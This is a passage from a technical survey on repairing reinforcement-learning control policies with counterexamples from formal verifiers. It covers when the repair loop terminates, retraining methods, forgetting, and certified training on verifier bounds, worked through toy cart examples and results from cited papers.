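An early-exit verifier may return x = 1/6 instead. The smallest value that satisfies this one constraint is θ = 1/6, so training stops there. The next counterexamples can be 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, with the N-th equal to

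1/2 − 1/(N + 2).

Each counterexample is real because it is larger than the current θ, and each time, training raises θ just far enough to remove it. But θ never reaches 1/2. After 100 rounds, θ is about 0.490, and the property still fails on 51% of the domain.

Here a few steps of gradient descent would fix the problem. Starting at 1/6 with steps of 0.25, x moves to 0.42, 0.67, 0.92 and then 1, where the projection stops it. The training loop built around the verifier *Hyperlyve* (2026) similarly moves each counterexample to the worst violation nearby. This takes much less computation than a global search, but the worst violation nearby may not be the worst in the domain. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) instead adds several points around each counterexample, so that training does not fit one isolated point. *Enumeration-Guided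 Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) samples from whole unsafe regions. On a pendulum task, this took an average of 1,563 iterations, compared with 1,934 for uniform sampling.

### Where termination is proved, disproved and open

The one-parameter example is part of a larger study of termination by Boetius and colleagues. They assume that each training step satisfies every constraint on the list, and their positive results also assume an optimal verifier.

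**Linear models.** Suppose f is linear in x and the domain is a bounded region with flat faces, such as a box. A linear function always has a minimum at a corner of such a region, so the verifier can always return a corner. Training has already made f non-negative at every corner on the list, so a new violation must be at a new corner. There are finitely many corners, so the loop ends. A box with four variables has 16 corners, so at most 16 rounds can fail. For 784 pixels the limit is 2⁷⁸⁴, which is too large to be a useful estimate of running time.

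This result covers linear regression and deep networks without nonlinear units. It also led to a better algorithm for repairing the regression models in a learned database index, which predict a number's position in a sorted list. Since only the two ends of each input interval matter, Boetius and colleagues could write down all the constraints at once and solve the problem directly. This repaired 72% of the models when errors of up to 100 positions were allowed, compared with 58% and 30% for two counterexample-guided methods. The direct method finds a solution whenever one exists, so the remaining 28% had no linear solution.

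**Single neurons.** As one input increases and the others stay fixed, the output of a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron either never falls or never rises. From any worst case in a box, we can therefore move each coordinate of x in turn to one end of its range without raising f. The resulting corner is also a worst case, so the argument for linear models applies.

**Unbounded domains.** Here the loop can run forever even with the worst counterexamples. Let the property be

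max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) − 1 ≥ 0 for every real x,

and let training minimise max(0, −θ). The value θ = −1 satisfies the property, at a loss of 1. But at θ = 0 the loss is 0, and x = 0 is a worst counterexample. Training can remove it at no cost by setting θ = 1. The next counterexample can be x = 1, which leads to θ = 2, and so on, further and further from the solution. Boetius and colleagues extend the example to a small ReLU network with two parameters, which may or may not end up in such a sequence. Their result rules out a general guarantee, but real sensors have limited ranges, so most practical domains are bounded.

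**Arbitrary counterexamples.** A verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds can keep the loop running forever, even for a linear model on a bounded domain, as the θ − x example shows.

**Neural networks on bounded domains.** Boetius and colleagues leave open whether the loop ends in this case, which matters most for policies. The worst counterexample can lie anywhere inside the domain and can move whenever the weights change, so counting the domain's corners does not settle the question. The construction for unbounded domains also fails, because counterexamples in a bounded domain cannot move off to infinity.

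A safety margin can guarantee that the loop ends, even with an early-exit verifier. Suppose training requires f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ m for every counterexample xᵢ on the list, with m > 0, and moving x by a distance d changes f by at most L·d, whatever weights training produces. A new counterexample has f < 0, so it lies more than m/L from every counterexample on the list. A bounded domain has room for only finitely many points that far apart. In the example with θ − x, a margin of 0.01 limits the loop to 100 rounds.

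This does not settle the open question, which concerns m = 0, and its conditions are hard to meet. Training has to succeed in every round, and L has to stay bounded, which it does not for a policy that switches abruptly between left and right. The limit can also be very large, about 10¹² for four variables scaled to [0, 1] with m = 0.01 and L = 10.

### Early exit was faster on the larger networks

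Boetius and colleagues also compared the two kinds of verifier in practice. They modified one tool, ERAN, so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or find the worst, and kept the training method the same. For the digit network, each of the 50 cases required the classification of 25 images to stay the same under small changes to the pixels. The aircraft networks had to satisfy a rule about the advice they give when another aircraft is far away and slow. Boetius and colleagues report the following shares of cases, counting running times within 30 seconds of each other as equal:

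| | Digits | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit took less time | 86% | 97% |
| Worst counterexample took less time | 6% | 0% |
| Early exit needed fewer rounds | 20% | 18% |
| Worst counterexample needed fewer rounds | 56% | 79% |

The worst counterexamples improved the networks more per round. In the 28 aircraft repairs that both methods finished, they led to fewer rounds in 27 and the same number in one. But finding them took so long that early exit was faster overall, and it repaired every network within the three-hour limit. With the worst counterexamples, six of the 34 aircraft repairs ran out of time, and these are the only cases in which early exit "needed fewer rounds". Accuracy after repair was almost identical. On two smaller kinds of network, the running times mostly differed by less than 30 seconds.

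None of the failed repairs resembled the endless sequence of counterexamples approaching 1/2. They failed because time ran out or because training could not remove the counterexamples it had. Nothing makes an ordinary verifier return counterexamples as unhelpful as those in the proof, and the small margin of 10⁻⁴ used in training may also have helped prevent such a sequence. For a similar network, early exit combined with a fast falsifier is the sensible default. There is less evidence for policies in a closed loop, because all of these properties concerned a single output.

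### Later work on the open case

Later papers mostly avoid the open case by making some part of the problem finite. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the loop to policies but cannot guarantee that it ends. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2023 results as the reason that fine-tuning a neural network has no termination guarantee.

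Restricting the weights to finitely many values, as a computer does anyway, can make the loop end. Each counterexample then rules out at least the current weights, so an exhaustive search must end. Gradient training is not exhaustive, so this guarantee doesn't cover it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) also points out that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and round them afterwards. Rounding can reintroduce a violation, so the last verifier run should use the rounded network.

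Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, works on policies that, like Trainify's, divide the state space into finitely many cells and take a single action in each. It follows the reachable states forwards until some of them could become unsafe, then looks for a different action that keeps them safe. If there is none, the mistake came earlier, so the method goes back a step and looks one step further ahead. Repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for a choice that satisfies all of them. Because there are finitely many cells, actions and steps, the procedure provably ends with either a verified policy or the answer "unknown". The proof assumes that the solver finds a joint repair whenever there is one.

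ReachECO repaired all five controllers for a car following another car and proved them safe forever. A fine-tuning method that was also given only the set of unsafe states produced no controller that was fully safe, even in simulation. But ReachECO's guarantee relies on changing actions cell by cell, so its proof does not apply to gradient training of a network's weights. Its benchmarks also have few state variables, and looking many steps ahead takes a lot of computation.

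### When to stop

Since the loop may not end by itself, engineers should decide in advance when to stop it. The reason for stopping determines what they can claim about the policy.

| Reason for stopping | Claim |
|---|---|
| A sound verifier proves the property | The property holds in every case in the domain, for the model and number of steps checked |
| The verifier proves only f ≥ −γ | No case violates the property by more than γ |
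| The verifier proves some pieces of the domain | The property holds on those pieces |
| N fresh random runs show no failure | With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3/N for starts drawn in the same way |
| A gradient or risk-guided search finds nothing | That search found no failure |
| Time runs out with counterexamples left | The policy is unsafe if any of them is real |

Only the first result establishes global safety. An incomplete verifier may never reach it, even for a safe policy, because of spurious counterexamples.

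A search that runs out of time is still useful if engineers plan for it. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) gives its search for counterexamples a short time limit and doubles it until the search finds a counterexample, proves that none exists, or reaches the maximum time allowed. In the last case, the solver still returns an upper bound on the size of any violation. For the cart, f ≥ −0.02 means that the pole's angle and the cart's position never exceed their limits by more than 2%. If the engineers had set both limits 2% inside the real ones, this bound would prove the real property.

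The 3/N rule requires new runs for the final test, because reusing the runs that supplied the training failures makes the policy look safer than it is. The rule does not apply to a gradient search, whose points are not random draws from the start states. Even a valid random test cannot rule out rare failures. One of Kresse and colleagues' controllers, for a simulated car, had no failures in 1,000 runs, which limits its failure rate only to about 0.3%. Their verifier found a possible violation after three steps. It may have been a rare real failure or a spurious one, but changing the action in 39 cells was enough to obtain a proof.

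If training cannot satisfy the constraints already on the list, more counterexamples will not help. An exact solver can show that no policy of the chosen form is safe, as it did for the database models. The engineers then have to change either the policy's form or the property. When gradient training fails, the cause may be a poor local minimum, so another starting point or a larger network is worth trying first.

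## Retraining the policy on counterexamples

A counterexample shows where a policy fails but not what it should have done there, so engineers need a way to turn the counterexample into a change of the parameters θ. They can supply the right action, penalise the failure, train a second network to predict failures, push the policy towards a specialist trained on the failing runs, or start new training episodes shortly before the failure.

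A cart with one state variable, its position x, is enough to compare some of these methods. Its next position is x′ = x + u, and the policy is u = −kx, with k as its only parameter. Starting from x = 1, the cart must be within 0.4 of the centre after one step. Since x′ = 1 − k, a policy with k = 0.5 leaves the cart at 0.5, which violates the property (failure A). Any k from 0.6 to 1.4 removes this failure.

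### A corrected action as a label

The most direct method pairs each failing state xᵢ with a better action aᵢ and trains the policy to copy it, by minimising

the sum over i of ‖π(xᵢ) − aᵢ‖².

For a policy that chooses among a few actions, the loss on a counterexample xᵢ is −log π(aᵢ | xᵢ), which falls as the correct action aᵢ becomes more likely. The update needs neither a simulator nor a reward, but it does need a source for the correct action.

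A planner that is too slow to control the system directly can still supply training examples. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2023) trains a fast network to imitate Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures before each move. Statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from sampled runs, finds situations where the network and the planner disagree, and the planner then provides more examples for those situations. One of the two test environments is Frozen Lake, in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole.

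A verifier can also take the expert's place. *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods* (2023) applies this idea to Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of every action in every state. At intervals during training, a model checker tests whether the policy of taking the highest-valued action in each cell of an icy grid reaches the goal from every start. If it does not, the agent learns from the counterexample as an "expert trajectory". Another model checker, PRISM, computes the chance of reaching the goal on slippery ice, and training can stop when this chance is high enough. On grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, ordinary Q-learning had almost no chance of success. The agent succeeded much more often with the verifier, especially on less slippery ice, although the plotted success rates do not go above 50%.

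A counterexample to "the policy always reaches the goal" is a run that ends in a hole or loops forever, so it is not obvious why an agent should copy it. An engineer can get a successful run by allowing every action in the model and having the model checker test the claim that the goal is unreachable. Any counterexample to that claim is a route to the goal. The paper, however, describes its expert trajectories as violations of the desired property and does not explain how the agent avoids learning the fault from them.

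The same group applied the idea to neural policies in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification* (Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues, 2026). They tested it on Frozen Lake and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They report higher success rates and, in the best case, 70% fewer training episodes. Both tasks take place on finite grids, which a model checker can solve completely without an abstract model.

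A policy that imitates an expert also learns the expert's mistakes. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) notes that a policy trained only to match a demonstrator cannot be expected to do better than the demonstrator. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from a continuous version of Frozen Lake in which about a third of the cells are holes. The expert ignores slipping and plans the shortest route, which passes close to the corners of holes, so it never reaches the goal. A policy that first imitated this expert and then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning followed a route that ended in a hole. The reward could not correct the mistake because the agent receives a reward only at the goal.

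Training on a correct label can change the policy more than the property requires. On the one-variable cart, an expert might choose u = −1, which brings the cart exactly to the centre. Copying this action moves k from 0.5 to 1, although 0.6 would have been enough, and the extra change can break other behaviour.

### A penalty at the failing state

A penalty asks only for what the property requires. With f as the safety margin, which is negative when the property fails, training minimises

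J(θ) + λ · (the sum over i of max(0, −f(θ, xᵢ))).

Each penalty term is zero once its counterexample satisfies the property. The weight λ sets how much the failures count relative to the task loss J. Suppose J = (k − 0.5)², perhaps because stronger pushes use more energy. For failure A, the penalty is λ(0.6 − k) while k is below 0.6. The total loss is lowest at k = 0.55 when λ = 0.1, so the cart still fails, and at k = 0.6 when λ is 0.2 or more.

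Engineers can therefore raise λ until the failure disappears, but a larger λ also makes the gradient steps larger. With λ = 10 and a learning rate of 0.03, the first step takes k from 0.5 to 0.8, well past the value needed.

This method needs no expert, but it needs the gradient of f with respect to θ. This gradient is easy to compute for a rule about a single decision. Over a long run, it can explode or vanish, like the gradient used to search for failing start states. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by subtracting the penalty from the reward and estimating its effect from sampled runs.

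Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, use such a penalty to reduce accidents while an agent is still learning. The agent explores the real environment and records what happens. When a statistical test indicates that it breaks the safety rule too often, exploration stops. A model checker then finds small parts of an abstract model in which the agent would exceed the permitted risk, and each part becomes a simulation that replays recorded transitions. If the agent reaches an unsafe state there, it receives a penalty. It learns from these runs with the usual Q-learning rule,

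Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward after taking action a in state s, r is the immediate reward or penalty, α is the learning rate and γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

The penalty first lowers the value of the last action before the failure. It lowers the value of an earlier action only if the best action in the next state has also lost value. The penalty thus spreads back to the last decision that could have prevented the failure. The agent then returns to the real environment, where it can still take any action but is less likely to take the risky ones.

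Ji and Filieri measured how safely the agent explored in four environments. Compared with ordinary learning, the safety rate rose from 30% to 57% on a grid task, from 34% to 44% on Frozen Lake, from 55% to 69% on a continuous version of the grid and from 68% to 78% for a simulated Mars rover. An older method that reshapes the reward reached 39% on the grid and 40% on Frozen Lake. The average relative increase in the safety rate was 40.3%. The paper's abstract presents this number as a reduction in violations, but violations fell by only about 29% on average. The agent also earned slightly more reward in three environments but less in the rover task. These rates describe the learning period, so the finished policy would still need its own safety check.

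### A learned safety critic

Computing f for a long run means simulating the run, and training may need f thousands of times. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, by Boetius and Leue, proposes a second network, the safety critic, to estimate it. For a start state s, the critic's output V(s) should equal the smallest safety margin on the run that the current policy produces from s. The method starts from recorded safe and unsafe runs and then repeats three steps:

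1. Train the critic, with the constraint that V(xᵢ) < 0 for every stored counterexample xᵢ from which the current policy still fails.
2. Train the policy for the highest expected return, with the constraint that V(xᵢ) ≥ 0 for every stored xᵢ.
3. Simulate the policy from every xᵢ. If any run still fails, go back to step 1.

The constraint in step 1 is essential because a critic that rates a starting state as safe when it leads to failure provides no signal for correcting the policy. In step 2, checking a constraint takes one evaluation of the critic instead of a simulated run.

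The weakness of this design is that the critic is trained on runs of earlier policies. Step 2 searches for parameters that the critic rates as safe, and it may find some that are actually unsafe. The simulations in step 3 catch such errors at the stored states, but only the verifier can catch them elsewhere. The paper also defines the critic as a function of the state alone. For gradient training, the critic's estimate has to change with the policy's actions, so a working version would probably also need the action as an input. Boetius and Leue report no experiments, so it is unknown how well the method works in practice.

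### A selective policy-gradient update

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021), train a specialist policy on the failures and then move the original policy towards it. They find failures with a Bayesian search of up to 200 simulated runs, which varies the start state and conditions such as the cart's mass. In each failing run they locate the "saddle point", the first state where the policy's action violates the property. The specialist's training runs start from states before that point. Its reward includes the task reward and β times the safety margin, so it learns to avoid the failure while still doing the task.

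The update to the original policy is a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Ordinary PPO maximises the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), with r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

The advantage A measures how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in state s. The function clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability much in one update. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta replace π_old in this ratio with the specialist and set A to 1. For each action that the specialist takes, the objective then simplifies to

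min(r, 1 + ε), with r = π_new(a | s) / π_specialist(a | s).

Suppose the specialist takes the right action with probability 0.8 and the original policy takes it with probability 0.1. If ε is 0.2, the objective rewards raising the original policy's probability until it reaches 0.96. The original policy is in effect imitating the specialist, with the specialist's actions as labels. The clipping no longer limits how far the policy can move from its old behaviour. The policy stays close to that behaviour only if there are few updates and they have little effect outside the failing runs.

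Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta compared the refined policy with three policies trained from scratch. The table gives the number of failures the search found for each policy.

| Task | Penalty only | Counterexamples only | Ordinary runs and counterexamples | Refined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 or 0 |
| Two-legged walker | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
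| Lunar lander | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

The pendulum result is uncertain because the paper's table lists 89 failures for the refined policy, but the search found none according to its text. The 89 may be a copying error, since the penalty-only policy has the same number. On the other three tasks, the refined policy did at least as well as any alternative and needed much less training. For the walker, the specialist and the update together took 2.82 million steps, whereas training from scratch on ordinary runs and counterexamples took 8 million. The comparison leaves out the training of the original policy, which is reasonable when engineers already have one.

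Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta acknowledge that their search cannot prove safety. It also assumes that the safety margin changes smoothly from run to run. With A fixed at 1, the update enforces the specialist's action even where that action causes a different kind of failure.

### Restarting before the failure

Training episodes can also start near the failure, so that the policy has to learn to avoid it on its own. This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, but it doesn't require an expert or gradients through the closed loop. The main difficulty is choosing how far before the failure to start.

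Consider a cart with position x and velocity v, where

x′ = x + v, v′ = v + u, with u between −1 and 1.

The track ends at x = 10, and the policy lets the cart roll at v = 3 without braking. The cart passes through positions 3, 6 and 9 and then reaches 12, beyond the end. Training from 12 is pointless because the failure has already happened. Starting at 9 doesn't help either, since the next position is 12 whatever the policy does. From 6, maximum braking takes the cart to 9 and then 11, which is also past the end. From 3, the same braking takes it to 6, 8 and 9, where it stops. An episode therefore has to start at least three steps before the violation.

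If every action leads to the same failure, every action has the same return, so every advantage is zero and the policy gradient carries no information about which to choose. Episodes that start at 6 or 9 would use up training time without teaching the policy to brake. Episodes that start at 3 let it compare a run that brakes with one that does not. Starting much earlier gives the policy more chances to avoid the failure, but it then takes longer to learn which of its many actions prevented it.

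In VESPA, König and colleagues find earlier starting states by reversing the recorded actions. In this example, reversing one step means computing v = v′ − u and then x = x′ − v, so the state (12, 3) with u = 0 leads back to (9, 3). Because the verifier works with boxes, the method keeps only the part of the violating box outside the safe set and reverses the step for that whole part. For cart-pole, König and colleagues compared 2, 6, 10 and 14 steps on a separate set of policies and chose 10.

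The car that must climb out of a valley needs a much longer lookback. It fails if it hasn't reached the hilltop by step 200, but the cause may lie in the first few swings. König and colleagues therefore trace these failures back all 200 steps, to the start states for which the verifier could not prove success.

VESPA draws each episode's start from a mixture of these regions and the ordinary start states. With probability 1 − p, the start comes from the ordinary distribution D₀. With probability p, it comes from one of the m failure regions b₁, …, bₘ:

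(1 − p) · D₀ + (p/m) · (U(b₁) + … + U(bₘ)),

where U(bᵢ) picks a state uniformly from region bᵢ. With p = 0.5, the value that König and colleagues use, and four failure regions, each region supplies 12.5% of the episodes.

Each region gets the same share of episodes regardless of its size, so a failure that ordinary training would encounter once in a million episodes can account for one in eight. But equal shares give too much weight to a failure that the verifier splits into several regions. If three of the four regions come from the same mistake at the left end of the track, that mistake gets 37.5% of the episodes and the other failure gets only 12.5%.

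VESPA then trains the tree with ordinary PPO for 100,000 simulated steps per round. It replaces PPO's own critic, which predicts reward, with an untrained one because the old critic learned from a different mix of states. Each episode runs only to the end of the verified horizon, so one that starts at step 55, ten steps before a violation, lasts at most 145 steps. On cart-pole, the first unsafe state also ends the episode and incurs a 100-point penalty.

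After each round, the verifier's result determines whether VESPA keeps the new policy. A cart-pole policy must be provably safe for at least as many steps as the current one, and a policy for the valley must be proven to succeed from a strictly larger share of the start region. Otherwise, VESPA discards the new policy and trains the current one again with different random numbers. This rule does not take the policy's reward into account. Training with restarts from failure regions led to longer proofs than training with ordinary starts alone.

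Restarting from spurious counterexamples, or from states the policy never reaches, wastes effort and can make a small tree perform worse in other states.

### When one repair undoes another

Forgetting means that training on new cases damages behaviour that was correct before. The one-variable cart shows how this happens. Suppose it sometimes carries a light load, so that each push moves it twice as far. From x = 1 it then arrives at

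x′ = 1 + 2u = 1 − 2k,

and staying within 0.4 of the centre requires k ≤ 0.7. Call a violation of this requirement failure B. (It also requires k ≥ 0.3, but failure A already demands more than that.) Both loads are safe when k is between 0.6 and 0.7.

The original policy, with k = 0.5, stops the light cart at the centre, so the verifier finds only failure A. If training then copies the label u = −1, k becomes 1 and the light cart overshoots to −1, which the verifier reports as failure B. The ideal action for the light load is u = −0.5, so training on B alone moves k back to 0.5, and failure A returns. The loop can alternate between these two values of k forever.

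Storing both counterexamples stops the cycle if the training signal allows a solution that fits both. Penalties allow one, because both are zero for any k between 0.6 and 0.7. The squared error on the two labels, however, is smallest at their average, k = 0.75, where the light cart stops at −0.5 and still fails. Labels that only just satisfy the property, −0.6 for the normal load and −0.7 for the light one, would give k = 0.65, which repairs both counterexamples.

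However, the list does not include B, because B was not a failure at first. Ordinary episodes help to catch such failures. If some of them use the light load, training encounters failure B as soon as k rises above 0.7, before the next verifier run. Ordinary episodes also preserve skills that no safety property covers, such as reaching the goal quickly. But they protect only cases that are sampled often enough. A rare failure can return unnoticed unless it is on the list, so a training loop needs both the list and ordinary episodes.

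Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's comparison shows the harm of leaving out ordinary runs. Their original policies had about 41 failures on the walking task and 80 on the pendulum, while the policies trained only on counterexamples had 145 and 102. These new policies started from scratch, so they had never learned to handle the ordinary cases, rather than forgetting how. A fine-tuned policy starts with those skills, but if it trains only on failures, nothing in the training preserves them.

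A safety critic can forget too, and Boetius and Leue describe how this could make their procedure run forever. The critic learns to recognise the original policy's failures, and the policy changes to avoid them. The critic then trains on the new policy's failures and may stop recognising the old ones, so the policy can return to its original parameters. The remedy is to keep the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data.

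When a policy has to satisfy several safety properties, correcting one violation can cause another. Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two agents on a grid. One is about to walk into a fire, but if it moves up to avoid the fire, it collides with the other agent. Their training penalises violations of every property at once, so the agent learns to wait for a step before moving up. They also replace the fixed advantage of 1 with an estimate from a critic trained with the specialist, and apply the update only if that estimate is positive.

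### When no policy satisfies every counterexample

Now suppose the cart must stop within 0.3 of the centre. The normal load then requires k ≥ 0.7 and the light load k ≤ 0.65, so no value of k satisfies both. Training with equal penalties settles at k = 0.65, where the light cart just passes and the normal one misses by 0.05. More episodes or a larger λ will not change this.

The policy observes only the position, which is 1 in both cases, so it has to choose the same push u for both loads. The normal load needs a u between −1.3 and −0.7, and the light load needs one between −0.65 and −0.35. These ranges do not overlap, so a more complex policy, even a neural network with a billion parameters, would also fail. A sensor that measures the load would solve the problem, because the policy could then choose −1 for the normal load and −0.5 for the light one.

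If the conflicting failures occur at different positions, say x = 1 and x = −1, a more flexible policy can satisfy both requirements by using one value of k on the right and another on the left. Some methods train separate controllers for different starting states. To choose a fix, engineers can compare what the policy observes in the conflicting cases. If the observations differ, they can make the policy more flexible. If the observations are identical but require different actions, they need better sensors or a weaker property.

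A counterexample can also be impossible to repair, even when considered alone. Gangopadhyay and colleagues sort failing runs by what the agents can still achieve. In some runs, the agents can avoid the violation and reach the goal. In others, they can stay safe only by giving up the goal, so training rewards safety instead of progress. For example, two robots carrying a package learned to stand still and balance it when walking on would have made them fall. The remaining runs start in states that are already unsafe or from which the agents cannot recover.

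Across three simulated tasks, the search found 437 counterexamples. Retraining the policies to reach the goal safely eliminated all but 45 of them, and retraining for safety alone eliminated all but 10. Those 10 were runs in which a four-legged robot started in a state from which no policy could recover. Engineers have to either change the robot or exclude those start states from the domain, which also removes them from any later guarantee.

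## Training on a verifier's bounds

Even when a policy has no counterexamples left, the verifier may be unable to prove it safe. For example, the earlier one-variable system x′ = x + u could have the policy u = −kx with k = 0.8, start states from −1 to 1, and an obstacle at positions from 1.5 to 2. The next position is 0.2x, so the system never comes near the obstacle. But interval arithmetic again gives x′ a range of [−1.8, 1.8], and the proof fails because this range overlaps the obstacle.

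Training on counterexamples cannot fix this. The safety margin is positive at every start state, so every penalty is zero and its gradient gives no direction for changing k. The verifier can still split the domain, and here one split at 0 is enough. For a neural policy with more state variables, the number of pieces can become very large. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that an earlier counterexample-guided method took 7.5 minutes to train a controller for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, and 8.9 hours to verify it. The task had eight state variables.

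The two steps differ so much because a counterexample loss measures the policy at single points, while a verifier has to bound it over whole boxes. The bound depends on the network's internals as well as its outputs, for example on how many ReLU inputs can change sign within a box. Two networks that behave almost identically can therefore take very different amounts of time to verify, and training on points doesn't favour the one that is faster to verify.

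### A loss computed from bounds

Certified training adds the verifier's bounds to the loss, so that gradient descent reduces the worst case over a region. In the example, interval arithmetic gives x′ an upper bound of 1 + k and a lower bound of −(1 + k). A suitable loss is

max(upper − 1.5, 0) · max(2 − lower, 0).

The first factor is positive when the range extends past the near edge of the obstacle, and the second is positive when the range starts before the far edge. Their product is positive only if the range overlaps the obstacle. At k = 0.8 the product is 0.3 × 3.8 = 1.14. The loss equals (k − 0.5)(k + 3) for k above 0.5 and zero otherwise. Its slope at k = 0.8 is 4.1, so gradient descent lowers k. With a learning rate of 0.05, k falls to about 0.6 after one step and 0.41 after two, where the loss is zero.

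A loss of zero here proves that the policy is safe from every start state in the region, whereas a counterexample loss of zero covers only the points in the list. But the original policy was already safe, and its loss of 1.14 came entirely from the looseness of the bounds. Training to remove that loss made the policy worse at its task. The system needs three steps to get from 1 to within 0.01 of zero with k = 0.8, but seven with k = 0.5, the largest value that gives zero loss.

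Tighter bounds avoid this side effect. If the verifier splits the domain at 0 or uses the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN, the range at k = 0.8 no longer reaches the obstacle, so the loss is zero and training doesn't change the policy. It therefore makes sense to try a tighter bound or a few more splits before training the policy on the loss.

The same approach works for neural networks because bound propagation consists of ordinary operations such as matrix multiplication. As Li and colleagues explain, the final bound is therefore differentiable with respect to the network's weights. Training can improve the bound by changing what the policy does or by making the network easier to bound. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 1, the verifier's linear upper bound is 0.5 too high at an input of 0. If training shifts the range to [−0.1, 1.9], the gap at 0 shrinks to 0.095. If the range becomes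 entirely positive, the gap disappears.

The idea also applies to controllers written as programs instead of neural networks. Marvel, the system described in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification*, trains such controllers. It computes how far an over-approximation of the closed loop's reachable states extends into the unsafe states, then reduces that distance with a form of gradient descent.

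### Extending the proof step by step

Loose bounds become a bigger problem over many steps. After 50 steps, the range of states computed for an untrained controller may cover most of the state space, and the gradient then gives little information about which decision to improve. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) presents a method for training neural policies to earn as much reward as possible, have no violations in sampled runs, and be provably safe for the first K steps from every start state. The training loss has a term for each aim. The term for provable safety penalises overlap between the verifier's computed ranges and the unsafe states, as in the example above.

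Wu and colleagues start with an ordinary controller trained without the verifier's bounds. They then require safety for a small number of steps and increase that number in stages. Each stage starts from a controller whose bounds are already fairly tight for the earlier steps, so most of the remaining looseness comes from the new steps.

Training on a longer horizon can undo earlier progress because the same weights control every step. A change that steers a drone around an obstacle at step 30 may bring it closer to another one at step 10. Wu and colleagues therefore keep a buffer of regions that have violated the property, or come close to violating it, at any stage and continue to train on them. The buffer works like a list of old counterexamples, but it stores regions instead of points and includes near misses, which are likely to be the first to fail when the weights change.

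Memory is another obstacle, because differentiating a 50-step bound requires storing the calculations for 50 copies of the policy and the physics. Wu and colleagues avoid this by cutting the horizon into segments. They compute a box that contains every state at the end of one segment, use it as the starting box for the next, and differentiate only through the last segment. If the segments were five steps long, a 50-step bound would need about as much memory as a 5-step one.

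Wu and colleagues call this incremental verification. It is sound because each box contains every state the system can reach at that step. Its bounds can be looser, since a box does not record how the state variables are related, but the earlier training tends to keep the intermediate boxes small. In a lane-following task, 20 rounds of training on one region over a 20-step horizon took 24.8 seconds with this method and 185.5 seconds without it. Over a five-step horizon, the times were almost the same.

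Even after all these stages, some start regions may remain unproved. The code that Wu and colleagues published saves a controller for each horizon and marks the file if its proof is incomplete. To close the gaps, the method trains additional controllers:

1. Verify the controller over all start regions for the full K steps, and store it with the regions where the proof succeeds.
2. Group the remaining regions by the kind of violation, for example a possible collision with the first obstacle, with the second, or with both.
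3. Fine-tune a copy of the controller for each group, verify it there, and store it with the regions it covers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every start region has a controller.

At the start of a run, the system looks up the region that contains its start state and uses the matching controller throughout. Each controller handles only part of the domain, and a failed attempt cannot undo the proof for regions that another controller already covers. Two controllers were enough for a car avoiding moving obstacles, and four for a drone moving in a vertical plane among fixed ones. With a single controller, the proof covered 97.6% of the start regions for that drone, but only 74.7% for a drone flying in three dimensions, the hardest task. Step 4 is not guaranteed to end, although it did on all the tasks that Wu and colleagues tried.

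They compared their controllers with five existing methods for safe reinforcement learning. In the table, "verified steps" is the longest horizon for which the verifier could prove safety from every start state.

| Task | State variables | Verified steps | Verified steps, best other method | Reward | Reward, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
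| Vehicle avoidance | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The proofs cover many more steps than those for the other controllers, but still only a short time. Each step of the quadrotor simulations lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps take one second and 15 steps take 0.3 seconds. The evidence for the rest of each 500-step episode comes from sampling. Wu and colleagues drew 10 million start states per task and found no failures. By the 3/N rule, this gives an upper bound of about 3 in 10 million on the failure rate for starts drawn in the same way. The best of the other methods failed from at least 5% of the sampled starts in vehicle avoidance and 11% in the 3D quadrotor task.

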